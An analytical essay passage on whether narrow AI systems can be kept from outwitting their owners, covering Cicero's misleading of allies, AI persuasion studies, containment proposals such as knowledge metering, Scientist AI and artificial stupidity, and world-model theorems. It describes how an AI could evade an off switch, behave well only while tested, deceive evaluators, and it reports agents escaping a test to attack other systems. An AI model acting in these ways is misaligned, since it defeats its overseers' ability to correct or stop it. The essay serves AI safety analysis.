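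Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, while its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game, and came second of the 19 who had played at least five. The site told its users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told them that a program was playing in these games. None of the messages sent during the games suggested that a player had noticed, though one player said afterwards that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot.

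Bakhtin and colleagues say they designed Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Each message was meant to match the move Cicero planned at the time. But Cicero could still mislead an ally in two ways. It recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so it can make one player a promise that matches its plan, change the plan while talking to another player and never tell the first. One of its filters also blocks messages that would make its planned move less valuable, such as one warning a player that Cicero is about to attack. The ally could therefore end the turn with a false belief even if every message was true when Cicero sent it. Teaching a machine never to state a falsehood would not stop it from misleading people in this way.

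Cicero comes closer to outwitting people in general than Pluribus does, but it too can do so only within one game. Its plans consist of orders to armies and fleets, so it cannot represent a plan to avoid being switched off. Its model of people is also limited, because it reasons about dialogue only in terms of players' moves in the current turn and doesn't account for how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. Having a model of people is also not enough to outwit them. A program that forecasts election results needs some model of voters, but it has no goal of getting anything from them.

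### Planning beyond the game

Carlsmith uses AlphaGo to separate planning from strategic awareness. AlphaGo plans, because it chooses moves by using a model of the game to predict where they will lead. But it is not strategically aware, because its model covers only the Go board. As a test of strategic awareness, he suggests asking whether a system could predict the results of trying to prevent its owners from switching it off, roughly as accurately as a person could, and whether it would use that knowledge when making its plans. A language model that has the knowledge but doesn't use it to plan fails the test. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request also fails, unless it chose its words to advance an objective of its own.

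*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds a precondition called situational awareness, which means that a system is aware that it is an AI system and of whether it is in training or in use. A system would need this awareness to outwit its developers in one obvious way, by behaving well whenever they are testing it and differently afterwards.

A machine can outwit people in some ways without knowing its own situation. Pluribus can win a poker hand by bluffing without knowing that it is a program. But a machine does need this knowledge to outwit people who are trying to switch it off or correct it, because it cannot plan around a switch that is missing from its model of the world. This kind of outwitting matters most for keeping control of AI.

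Outwitting people depends more on planning across fields. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about a program that could only buy and sell shares, but did so well enough to gather a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that people would close the stock markets rather than accept this, and require traders to sign for their shares in person. A program that could reason only about prices could not counter this, because its plans would not account for people closing the market. One that could also plan in law and politics might lobby to keep the exchange open, or move its money before the exchange closed.

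The second reader assumed that people would notice soon enough and agree on what to do. The first also worried about the program's owners, who could spend the money on other things and could do plenty of damage without the program outwitting anyone. Still, the example suggests that planning across fields is close to necessary when people are free to change the rules. The machine also needs a way to carry out its plan.

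### Persuading strangers by text

Outwitting people may take nothing more than a text conversation. The best evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

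In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation with a partner who was trying to persuade them, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers randomly assigned them a human or an AI persuader and did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were general language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

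The human persuaders had a strong incentive, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. The table gives the shift each group produced, in scale points relative to the control group, and how many more points the AI systems gained.

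| Human persuaders | Number | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

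In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between group averages, and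 the restriction changed both length and speed, so the number of claims may not fully explain the advantage.

These results weaken the first premise, which the failure of self-play at Diplomacy had supported. Even at human speed, the AI could match debaters of international standard. It needed no more skill with people to surpass them, only the rapid production of information, which is the kind of superhuman ability the proposal would keep. A machine with a merely human understanding of people might therefore become a superhuman persuader just by working faster. The same experiment also suggests an easy way to limit this ability. Developers could slow a machine down and shorten its messages, though it would still be as persuasive as an expert.

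The experiments also show how easily people can be misled. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false. A machine that invented its facts might therefore mislead people without any special skill at deception.

Persuasion is not the same as outwitting, however. The participants were paid volunteers with little reason to resist, and researchers had told the AI what to argue for. An owner who knows that a machine is trying to stay switched on is likely to be more careful. The persuaders were also strangers, and someone the participants knew and trusted might have done better than any of them.

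The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the conversations on policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Fading matters a great deal in politics, but it wouldn't help an owner who had been persuaded to make an irreversible decision.

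A machine with access to computer networks can act in other ways. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test in July and attacked another company's systems.

### Whether all five would be enough

A machine with all five parts might still lose, because people can resist and there are many of them. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Davis (2014) accuses Bostrom of assuming that the machine would win. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*.

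Davis's first objection is that more intelligence need not bring a proportionate increase in power. Bostrom argued that a comparatively small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans their enormous power over the world. Davis answers that a much larger increase during the evolution of earlier animals had no such effect. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, but Davis suggests it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

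MIRI replies that machines could have advantages that elephants lack, above all speed. Bostrom thinks that a machine could in principle run at least a million times faster than a brain, which would let it do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Davis had anticipated this point, and wrote that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine can do the same things given enough time. MIRI thinks the time saved is what makes such a machine dangerous, though it accepts that thinking faster won't help much if the next step is to build an enormous particle accelerator.

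The persuasion experiments support MIRI on this point, at least on a small scale. A slow AI could eventually have made all 37 of its claims, but the other person would have left before it finished. Speed can decide the outcome against people because they keep acting while the AI works.

Davis's other main objection is that Bostrom assumes a superintelligence could outsmart the united efforts of eight billion people. MIRI answers that Bostrom never claims such a machine would be all-powerful, and that it would not have to be, since humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful.

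The evidence favors Davis. The AI systems in the persuasion experiments beat every group of people that the researchers tested, yet more than half of the participants who started out opposed were still unconvinced at the end. That is far short of being able to overcome all of humanity. But his objection is less reassuring than it seems, because a machine doesn't have to face everyone at once. It could need to outwit only the owner who can switch it off, and everyone else may not know that anything is happening.

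Davis thinks an off switch is easy to provide. Engineers could put a device inside the machine, out of its reach, that cuts the power when it receives a signal. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a response on a discussion forum, lists ways the machine could get around this. For example, it could behave well until it had built a copy of itself without a switch, or until so much of the world's infrastructure depended on it that switching it off was unthinkable. To build the copy, the machine would have to understand its own situation and plan in several fields. But the world might come to depend on the machine without any planning on its part, if it was very useful.

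The two sides also disagree about morality, which bears directly on savants. Davis argues that a master manipulator would need a good understanding of what people consider moral, since people distrust anyone who seems to have no morals. If the machine understands human morality that well, he sees no great technical difficulty in getting it to behave morally. MIRI replies that a machine could understand human morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. MIRI is surely right, since successful con men understand what their victims consider moral and cheat them anyway.

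The proposal to build savants relies only on the first half of Davis's argument. If manipulation depends on understanding people, a machine without that understanding will be bad at manipulation, whatever its goals are. But it will also be bad at recognising what its owners would object to. A machine that doesn't know what people value can harm them without trying to outwit them, so a designer who leaves out an understanding of people also leaves out something that could have made the machine safer.

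## Which abilities would have to be withheld

To stop a machine from outwitting its owners, a designer could withhold an understanding of people, general knowledge of the world, the pursuit of goals, or raw computing power. Each limit removes a different part of the machine's ability to outwit people and makes it less useful in a different way.

A machine that designs hypersonic aircraft would need to do an enormous amount of calculation but, on the face of it, would need no skill with people. These aircraft fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and the air heats them so much that engineers can't settle the shape, structure, engine and cooling one at a time. A thinner wing, for example, may reduce drag but melt.

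| Withheld | What the aircraft machine could still do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world | Turn technical requirements into designs | Work out who owns it or how they could switch it off |
| Models of people | The same, using facts about weather, materials and airports | Predict what would convince an engineer |
| Agency | Answer questions about the aircraft, its buyers and its critics | Carry out a plan of its own |
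| Raw capacity | Discuss designs about as well as a human engineer | Calculate better than people |

### Facts about the world

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed separating a machine's ability to learn from what it knows. He considered a hypothetical situation in which AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody understands their inner workings, commercial pressure guarantees that people will use them, and nobody knows how to control a superintelligent agent. He wanted a superhuman learner that started out about as ignorant as a newborn baby, which can learn any language but doesn't yet know a word of one. Its teachers could then decide what it would know.

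MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest specification of a system. The scheme has four steps.

1. Developers take an AI system that is able to rewrite AI systems and have it rewrite itself. They ask for the smallest version that can still pass a set of demanding tests after a course of teaching. Any fact that the course will supply is dead weight, so the rewriting removes it.
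2. They teach this small learner general study skills and then a single field. They control everything it receives, which Drexler calls "knowledge metering".
3. They can compress it again after the teaching, to strip out whatever the field doesn't require. This can even remove its ability to learn anything more.
4. They start every task from the same saved copy, so the machine carries nothing over from one job to the next.

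Reasoning alone can't recover most knowledge, and the scheme relies on this. A learner that has never seen a dictionary cannot deduce whether the people outside speak English or Chinese, let alone what their words are. It also cannot deduce the mass of the electron or the parts of chemistry that depend on it. Drexler applies the same argument to plans, since a plan for escaping from a particular laboratory has to contain facts about that laboratory, which the learner doesn't have.

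Drexler gives the example of hypersonic aircraft design. The machine would need knowledge of structures, mechanics, heat and aerodynamics. He writes that keeping out language, politics and geophysics "may require attention, but need not always be difficult". Engineers would tell a separate program what they wanted, and it would pass on only a physical description of the task, though joining specialist systems together brings its own risks. A catalogue of past designs would replace memory, so the machine could look up a good cooling duct without a record of who had asked for it.

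The weak point is that a very good learner could infer withheld information from the data it is allowed to see. A specification that limits acceleration suggests that something fragile will be on board. The size of the seats indicates the size of the passengers, and a table of air density against height contains information about the planet. Drexler admits that for everyday information about the world, the extent of such inferences may be "extraordinarily hard to judge". He proposes combining several limits. Even if a task reveals something, the machine loses it at the next reset, and a machine that can no longer learn will get less from it. The machine can also reply only in drawings and numbers.

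This seems a good answer for aircraft. Knowing that passengers are fragile is very different from knowing that the owner plans to switch the machine off on Friday. But the machine would still learn extraordinarily quickly, at least until the second compression, and on Chollet's definition that makes it highly intelligent. It stays narrow only because engineers control what information it receives. An engineer who carelessly attached an email thread to a specification could undo much of that control until the next reset.

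The scheme also relies on an AI to do the compressing, and that AI, which nobody fully trusts, might hide a plan inside the product. Drexler replies that a plan takes up space, so a rewrite for compactness would tend to remove it, and that developers can throw away a needlessly complicated structure without understanding it. Developers could also go back to a version saved before the trouble began. These replies work only if, as Drexler assumes, the ability to improve AI appears before the ability to scheme, or developers can find a path on which it does.

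In 2015 he could point out that machine learning already kept learning and knowledge apart, since a compact learning program acquired its knowledge from data afterwards. That separation is less clear in today's language models. Aguirre notes that general-purpose systems can learn new tasks while in use. They seem to get this ability from the same broad training that gives them their facts, which makes it hard to keep one without the other.

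### Models of people

Developers could instead let the machine learn freely about the physical world and restrict only what it can learn about minds. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes such a machine. "Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who worked when it was unfashionable for scientists to discuss people's inner mental lives. The machine could model people only in a few simple, approved ways. A machine that designs aircraft could use a table of pilots' reaction times, but couldn't model what the chief engineer thinks of its latest proposal.

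Enforcing this would be hard, because the machine's builders would need a reliable way to tell whenever it was modelling a person. Arbital also includes models of things that people only partly affect, which for an aircraft could mean ticket sales, air traffic or maintenance crews' mistakes. Another approach is to use a machine that can't improve itself and have people approve each new subject before it starts. But the machine might try to open a forbidden subject once a second, and the people would have to keep up.

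*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a reason to withhold knowledge of people from a machine even if nobody suspects it of scheming. Its example is a machine that designs a city's transport system, but the argument applies equally to aircraft. Engineers will inspect a design before they build it. If the machine knows nothing about engineers, a design that looks good to them probably is good. But if it has learned what engineers approve of, it may produce a design that looks good to them without being good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare a student who studies the subject with one who studies past exam papers. Both may get high marks, but the second student's marks are weaker evidence of knowing the subject.

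Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the designs the machine might submit are sound, and that the engineers pass 90 per cent of the sound designs and 5 per cent of the unsound ones. A design that passes then has a two in three chance of being sound. If the machine's knowledge of engineers raises that 5 per cent to 60, the chance falls to one in seven, even though the engineers are as careful as before.

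Keeping a machine ignorant of people doesn't entirely remove the problem. When engineers reject a design, they will probably adjust the machine and try again, and after enough rounds they may have a machine whose designs fool them by accident. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only when people revise the machine, not each time the machine searches for a design.

Kumar and Garrabrant also consider bugs. Suppose a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong, and the machine pursues the opposite of its intended objective. The result is likely to be less terrible if the objective was about solving puzzles than if it was about what people want. They also argue that a machine that models people accurately is close in design to one that manipulates them.

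Scott Garrabrant explained what he meant by "close" in a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. His main worry is that nobody could tell, by looking inside a machine, whether it is modelling people or manipulating them. He is less worried that it will suddenly switch from one to the other. He suggested that with twenty years of hard work, researchers might learn to tell whether a machine is thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether it is using its model of people legitimately or to manipulate them.

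Shah was more optimistic about oversight, but he pointed out that how people supervise a machine affects what it learns about them. A machine graded only on the results of wind-tunnel tests learns little about the engineers grading it, while one whose reasoning is graded step by step learns what they find convincing. Developers may therefore have to choose between keeping a machine ignorant of its supervisors and supervising how it reasons. Shah thought that how much a machine models people depends mainly on its task, and he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. But he doubted that researchers could often train a machine to reason well about science in general without having it learn from people. Doing so might require something like repeating evolution.

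The proposal known as STEM AI would try to avoid using people as teachers by training a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use tools that look inside the model to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. It could still work on aircraft design, protein folding and much of materials science, but not on how to make AI do what people want, because that research is about people. It could therefore speed up the technology needed for dangerous AI without helping to make that AI safe.

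A machine that knows nothing about people also can't warn them of side effects. If engineers asked for the fastest aircraft that can carry forty passengers, the machine might design one whose sonic boom breaks windows along its route, or whose fuel poisons the ground crew, without mentioning either problem. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that explicit instructions usually leave out something people care about. They also doubt that a machine could be completely ignorant of people, since even a puzzle contains some information about whoever set it.

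They propose that people turn what they want into a technical specification themselves, and that researchers develop ways to measure side effects without relying on knowledge of what people value. The aircraft machine could report the pressure of the shock wave at ground level and the contents of the exhaust without any information about whether people mind them. This works fairly well for aircraft, because engineers already write detailed specifications and the side effects are physical quantities. It would work much less well for a city's transport, where the side effects include who can still get to work. In both cases, the machine reports only what somebody thought to ask for or what a general measure of disturbance picks up.

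In a comment on the Arbital page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said he would be shocked if people accepted such a huge loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also doubted that the restriction made the problem much easier. He argued that if a machine becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people, something is already deeply wrong with it and will probably cause harm some other way.

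Christiano's first objection is weaker for a machine with a purely technical job, which would lose little by knowing nothing about minds. His second is partly right, since a machine with bad goals can do harm by designing bad aircraft, whether or not it understands people. But the limit is meant as a safeguard for when something has gone wrong, and a faulty machine that can't model its owners is easier to catch and switch off. The limit isn't enough by itself, as Arbital concedes, because builders would still have to solve most of the problem of making such a machine accept correction.

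### Agency

The problem of side effects largely disappears if the machine can know any amount about people but doesn't act. A machine of this kind that designs aircraft could warn that a plane's sonic boom will wake a city of a million people, that the residents will sue and that they will probably win. It could answer questions on almost any subject, so it would not be a savant, and its owners would be relying on its lack of agency for safety.

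Aguirre puts agency alongside two other properties. He argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy (acting without supervision), high generality and high intelligence in one system. Together they make people so effective, and together they would let a machine replace people altogether. He expects a system that lacks one of them to be much easier to control. An aircraft designer could lack any of the three:

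- With little autonomy, it is a brilliant general adviser that answers a question and waits for the next one.
- With little generality, it runs simulations by itself for weeks but can't do anything except design aircraft.
- With little intelligence, it manages the whole project from budget to press releases, about as well as a mediocre trainee.

Only the version with little generality could be a savant. Aguirre also values narrowness for making a system's range of behaviour predictable. We can be sure that a top chess program will make a chess move, even though we can't predict which one. With a general system, we can't be sure what kinds of things it will do either.

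Of the three properties, however, autonomy is the hardest to withhold, because it is much easier to add than intelligence or generality. An owner could turn the general adviser into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly asks it what to do next, carries out the answer and reports the result. Owners also face commercial pressure to add autonomy.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) develop the most detailed proposal for AI without agency, which they call Scientist AI. One part would produce theories to explain data, the other would use those theories to answer questions, and both would track the uncertainty in their outputs. They want it to explain what people do without imitating them, because a system that learns by imitating people may acquire their drives, including the drive to survive. They propose using it to help scientists,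 check the actions of AI agents, and help build more intelligent AI safely.

They also recognise that people will build agents anyway, and list ways to make those agents less dangerous. Developers can confine an agent's knowledge to one field, restrict its actions, and let it plan only a short way ahead. A Scientist AI can then estimate the harm each proposed action might do and block the risky ones. The aircraft designer could be such an agent if it knew only about aircraft, could only run simulations, and planned no further than the end of the day. Several limits would all have to fail before it became dangerous, whereas a savant that relies on ignorance alone has only one.

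A machine that only makes predictions can still affect the world. If it forecasts that a titanium supplier will go bankrupt, customers may leave and cause the bankruptcy. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence. This removes the incentive to choose a forecast for the effects it would have.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn the idea into a mathematical argument. They want a predictor $Q$ that answers every question as an ideal reasoner would after seeing all the data:

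$$Q(y\mid x)\approx P_n(y\mid x),\qquad P_n(\cdot)=P_0(\cdot\mid D_n)$$

Here $y$ is a statement that might be true, such as "this heat shield will survive the flight", and $x$ is what is given in the question. $P_0$ contains the probabilities before any data, $D_n$ is a set of $n$ pieces of data, and $P_n$ contains the probabilities after accounting for that data.

The data are labeled. If a manufacturer's brochure states that a coating withstands 2,000 degrees, the system records that the manufacturer claimed this, along with the source and date, but doesn't record the claim as fact. The predictor then has to explain why somebody would write the claim, and one possible explanation is that the manufacturer wanted to sell the coating. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so Bengio and colleagues think it would have no reason to prefer one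 outcome over another.

Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail compares the probability of harm if it answers, $p_1$, with the probability of harm if it stays silent, $p_0$. It withholds the answer if

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}>\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that people set. For example, if an answer would raise the probability of a fatal crash from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the left side is about 2.3. The system would withhold that answer if the threshold were 2 and release it if the threshold were 3.

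The predictor supplies these probabilities itself, so a dangerous one might understate them. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce such a predictor. Roughly, this is because hiding a danger takes many wrong answers that are consistent with each other. To hide a fatal flaw in a heat shield, a predictor would have to be wrong about the melting, the cracking, the test results and the crash. If this took ten independent errors and each had a one in ten chance, all ten would happen by accident about once in ten billion times.

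My figures treat the errors as independent, which is a simplification.

A single cause could produce all of them, such as one faulty laboratory making every measurement of the material. The proof assumes instead that dangerous predictors are rare before training starts and that training doesn't push towards them. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by poor data. There is also no finished system to test, since the paper lists requirements for the labelling step but gives no complete method for it.

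The most serious objection is that a short program can turn an adviser into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the predictor inside an agent. They would put any agency into separate code that people can read and that the guardrail controls. This protects a careful owner, but a careless or malicious one can leave the guardrail out and would then have a machine that predicts people extremely well and can be asked how to deceive them. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls.

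Withholding agency also gives up a savant's main attraction, which is that its safety doesn't depend on its goals. A Scientist AI would have most of the abilities needed to outwit people and would be safe only if it really had no goals. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this as a bet that developers can direct growing capability toward explanation and away from open-ended action. If the bet failed, the machine could use its knowledge of people to pursue whatever goals it turned out to have.

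### Raw capacity

The broadest limit is to make the machine less capable at everything. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, call a machine artificially stupid at a task if its designers have deliberately limited it to human ability. Designers already do this for other reasons. They program chatbots to make typing errors so that they pass for human, and video game enemies to miss their first shot so that the player has time to react.

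Trazzi and Yampolskiy would cap a general system's hardware at or below human level to make it safer. They consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe because the machine could hold nearly all of English Wikipedia, which took up about 12 gigabytes compressed. Its working memory would hold only two or three items at once, and it would take longer to make complicated decisions, as people do. They would forbid it to rewrite its own code, and perhaps encrypt the code to make that harder.

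They would also build in human biases. The planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long plans will take, is supposed to stop the machine from successfully planning a takeover. Functional fixedness, the tendency to see only the usual use of an object, would stop it from using things in malicious ways. The spotlight effect would make it overestimate how closely people were watching it.

In the aircraft example, the hardware cap would hardly restrict the machine. Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote an estimate that the brain performs at most $10^{17}$ operations per second. If an airflow simulation takes $10^{15}$ operations, a machine running at that maximum could finish it in a hundredth of a second. One limited to human skill at arithmetic, say one sum per second, would need about 32 million years. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognise that capping operations is not enough and say that designers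 must also limit the machine's arithmetic, but the savant proposal is meant to preserve superhuman arithmetic.

The remaining machine would have ordinary human ability. It could write reports and discuss designs, which would be useful, but it would not be obviously safe. Ordinary ability is enough to persuade people to change a machine's code, as confidence tricksters show, though Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that a machine of at most human intelligence couldn't do this. The biases are doubtful protection too, since people who suffer from the planning fallacy have still organised coups.

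Making a machine exactly as limited as a person would also require a thorough description of human abilities and limits. Trazzi and Yampolskiy show that writing this description is at least as hard as building a machine that can pass for human in any conversation. So the developers might need a very good model of humans to make the machine safe. Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that general intelligence may be impossible under such heavy restrictions, and that the design offers no route to a safe superintelligence.

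A cap can be more selective, like the limit on speed and length that removed AI's advantage over coached debaters. An owner could let the aircraft machine calculate at full speed but limit what it sends people to one page of text a day, or to drawings. This would give it fewer opportunities to persuade anyone, although it would not help if a single page was persuasive enough.

### When the one field is software

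Aircraft design is a convenient example because it produces aircraft rather than software. Rees's co-founders, Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, had riskier fields in mind, including software. They argued in The Conversation that if computers became better programmers than people, technology would advance at the speed of silicon instead of the speed of human thought and communication.

Withholding facts about the world would work less well if the same company built a machine that only writes software. Drexler's compressed learner would lose its history, biology and languages, but it would keep the kind of knowledge found in mathematics, logic and computer science, because learning itself requires it. Those are the subjects a programmer needs most. His scheme even begins with an AI that is good at writing AI.

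Human models are easy enough to withhold from an AI that writes programs, since much programming requires no knowledge of people. But that AI could still write a learning program, which its owner could then train on people's letters and conversations. STEM AI has the same weakness, because a model that works only on technical problems can still produce models that work on everything else. Removing agency doesn't fix this either, because an AI that acts only on request can still write an agent if someone asks for one.

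A cap on capacity applies only to the machine that has it. The programs that machine writes can run on other computers, with more memory and no built-in biases. The owner would have to impose the same limits on every program the machine wrote, and on any programs those programs wrote. People could read each program before running it, but a machine far better at programming than they are will write code faster than they can check it.

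## Whether skill in one field brings skill in others

A machine that writes programs becomes general only if somebody runs the general system it has written. A savant might also gain skills in other fields just by getting better at its own task. The argument for this has three steps.

1. Hard tasks reward general methods. A machine that has to solve harder and harder problems in one field will do better by planning ahead, testing guesses and working out causes than by memorising tricks.
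2. General methods apply to people too. If a machine can work out what makes a bridge fail, it can use the same method to work out what makes a guard open a door.
3. A machine pushed far enough in one field therefore gains the means to outwit people, even if nobody trained it to.

If this argument holds, developers can't keep a machine narrow just by giving it one job. They would also have to stop it from getting too good at that job, even though they are building it for that skill.

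Tooby (2015), a co-founder of evolutionary psychology, took the opposite view in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*. He proposed that a program that makes you intelligent about one thing "makes you stupid about others". Brains and computers are tiny compared with the universe, so a useful program has to ignore nearly everything. A program for predicting the path of a thrown ball, for example, is quick because it ignores the thrower's mood. He concluded that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that people get their breadth from a large bundle of separate programs, which he called idiot savants. One training method has since produced language models that can write contracts, code and poems, which counts against the strongest form of his law. But they were trained on contracts, code and poems, so they don't show that skill at one leads to skill at another.

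Part of the disagreement arises because "general method" can mean either a method that engineers use to build machines or one that a machine itself uses. DeepMind's engineers built AlphaGo with techniques that also worked for other board games, but AlphaGo could only play Go. The argument's second step holds only if the machine itself uses a general method and has some information about people to apply it to.

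### A theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supports the first step. It proves, roughly, that an agent that reliably achieves many goals, each with several stages, must have learned an accurate world model, meaning a model that predicts what will happen after each possible action. This holds however developers built the agent.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

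- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions, and the chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent accepts goals with up to $n$ stages, including a choice between two such goals. Its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

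Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A good robot will fetch the engineer if the repair is difficult, and attempt the repair if engineers are hard to find. Its choice is therefore evidence of which option is more likely to work.

The proof uses choices like this to recover the world model. Suppose a lever opens a hatch some unknown share of the time. An observer tells the agent to pull the lever ten times and lets it aim for either at most three openings or more than three. A competent agent will usually aim for the likelier result. By changing the cut-off and noting where the agent's choice switches, the observer can estimate how often the lever works. The error in this estimate satisfies

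$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the true probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. If the lever works half the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle 11 stages, 0.07 for 101 stages, and 0.02 for 1,001 stages. An agent that can pursue long enough goals must have an accurate model, even if it fails often.

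Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As they trained agents on longer records of random behaviour, the agents learned to achieve longer goals. The average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the theorem, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption.

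Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. If the next action has to achieve the goal, an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. Such an agent doesn't need a world model, though it may have one.

The theorem's world model covers only the environment in which the agent acts, so a savant that acts only on a game board needs no model of people. But the proof requires the agent to succeed only at a small set of simple goals. Richens and colleagues infer that learning some sets of simple tasks would, in principle, give an agent enough knowledge for any other task in the same environment. A hospital that trained a robot for a few jobs on its wards might therefore get one that knew enough to do many others, including jobs that nobody wanted it to do. So giving a machine a short list of jobs limits it less than keeping people out of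 the environment where it learns them.

The theorem is less informative about the situation that matters most here, an owner trying to switch the machine off. It applies only where some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, which excludes environments where a machine can be shut down for good. Its bound is also loose for rare events. If the owner reaches for the switch on one occasion in a thousand, and the agent can handle 101 stages with $\delta$ at 0.1, the permitted error is nearly five times the probability, so the agent could satisfy the theorem without having learned anything useful about the switch.

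The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain a world model, but it doesn't show that the agent plans with it. It also requires the agent to see the whole state of its environment, and nobody can see what other people believe. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims to remove that requirement. If it succeeds, the theorem would cover settings more like those where people deceive each other, though a machine would still need a model of people only if it acted among them.

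### Benchmark scores that rise together

Language models provide the most obvious evidence that abilities spread, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) took 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-duplicates, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests covering subjects such as arithmetic, reading and specialist knowledge. The average correlation between test scores was 0.73, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One general factor, a single number for each model, accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores.

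More recent work finds much the same. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 versions of recent models on the same 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79 per cent of the variation. Epoch AI compares how benchmarks rank models and finds a median correlation of 0.73. The figure is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on benchmarks in other categories nearly as well as on others in the same category.

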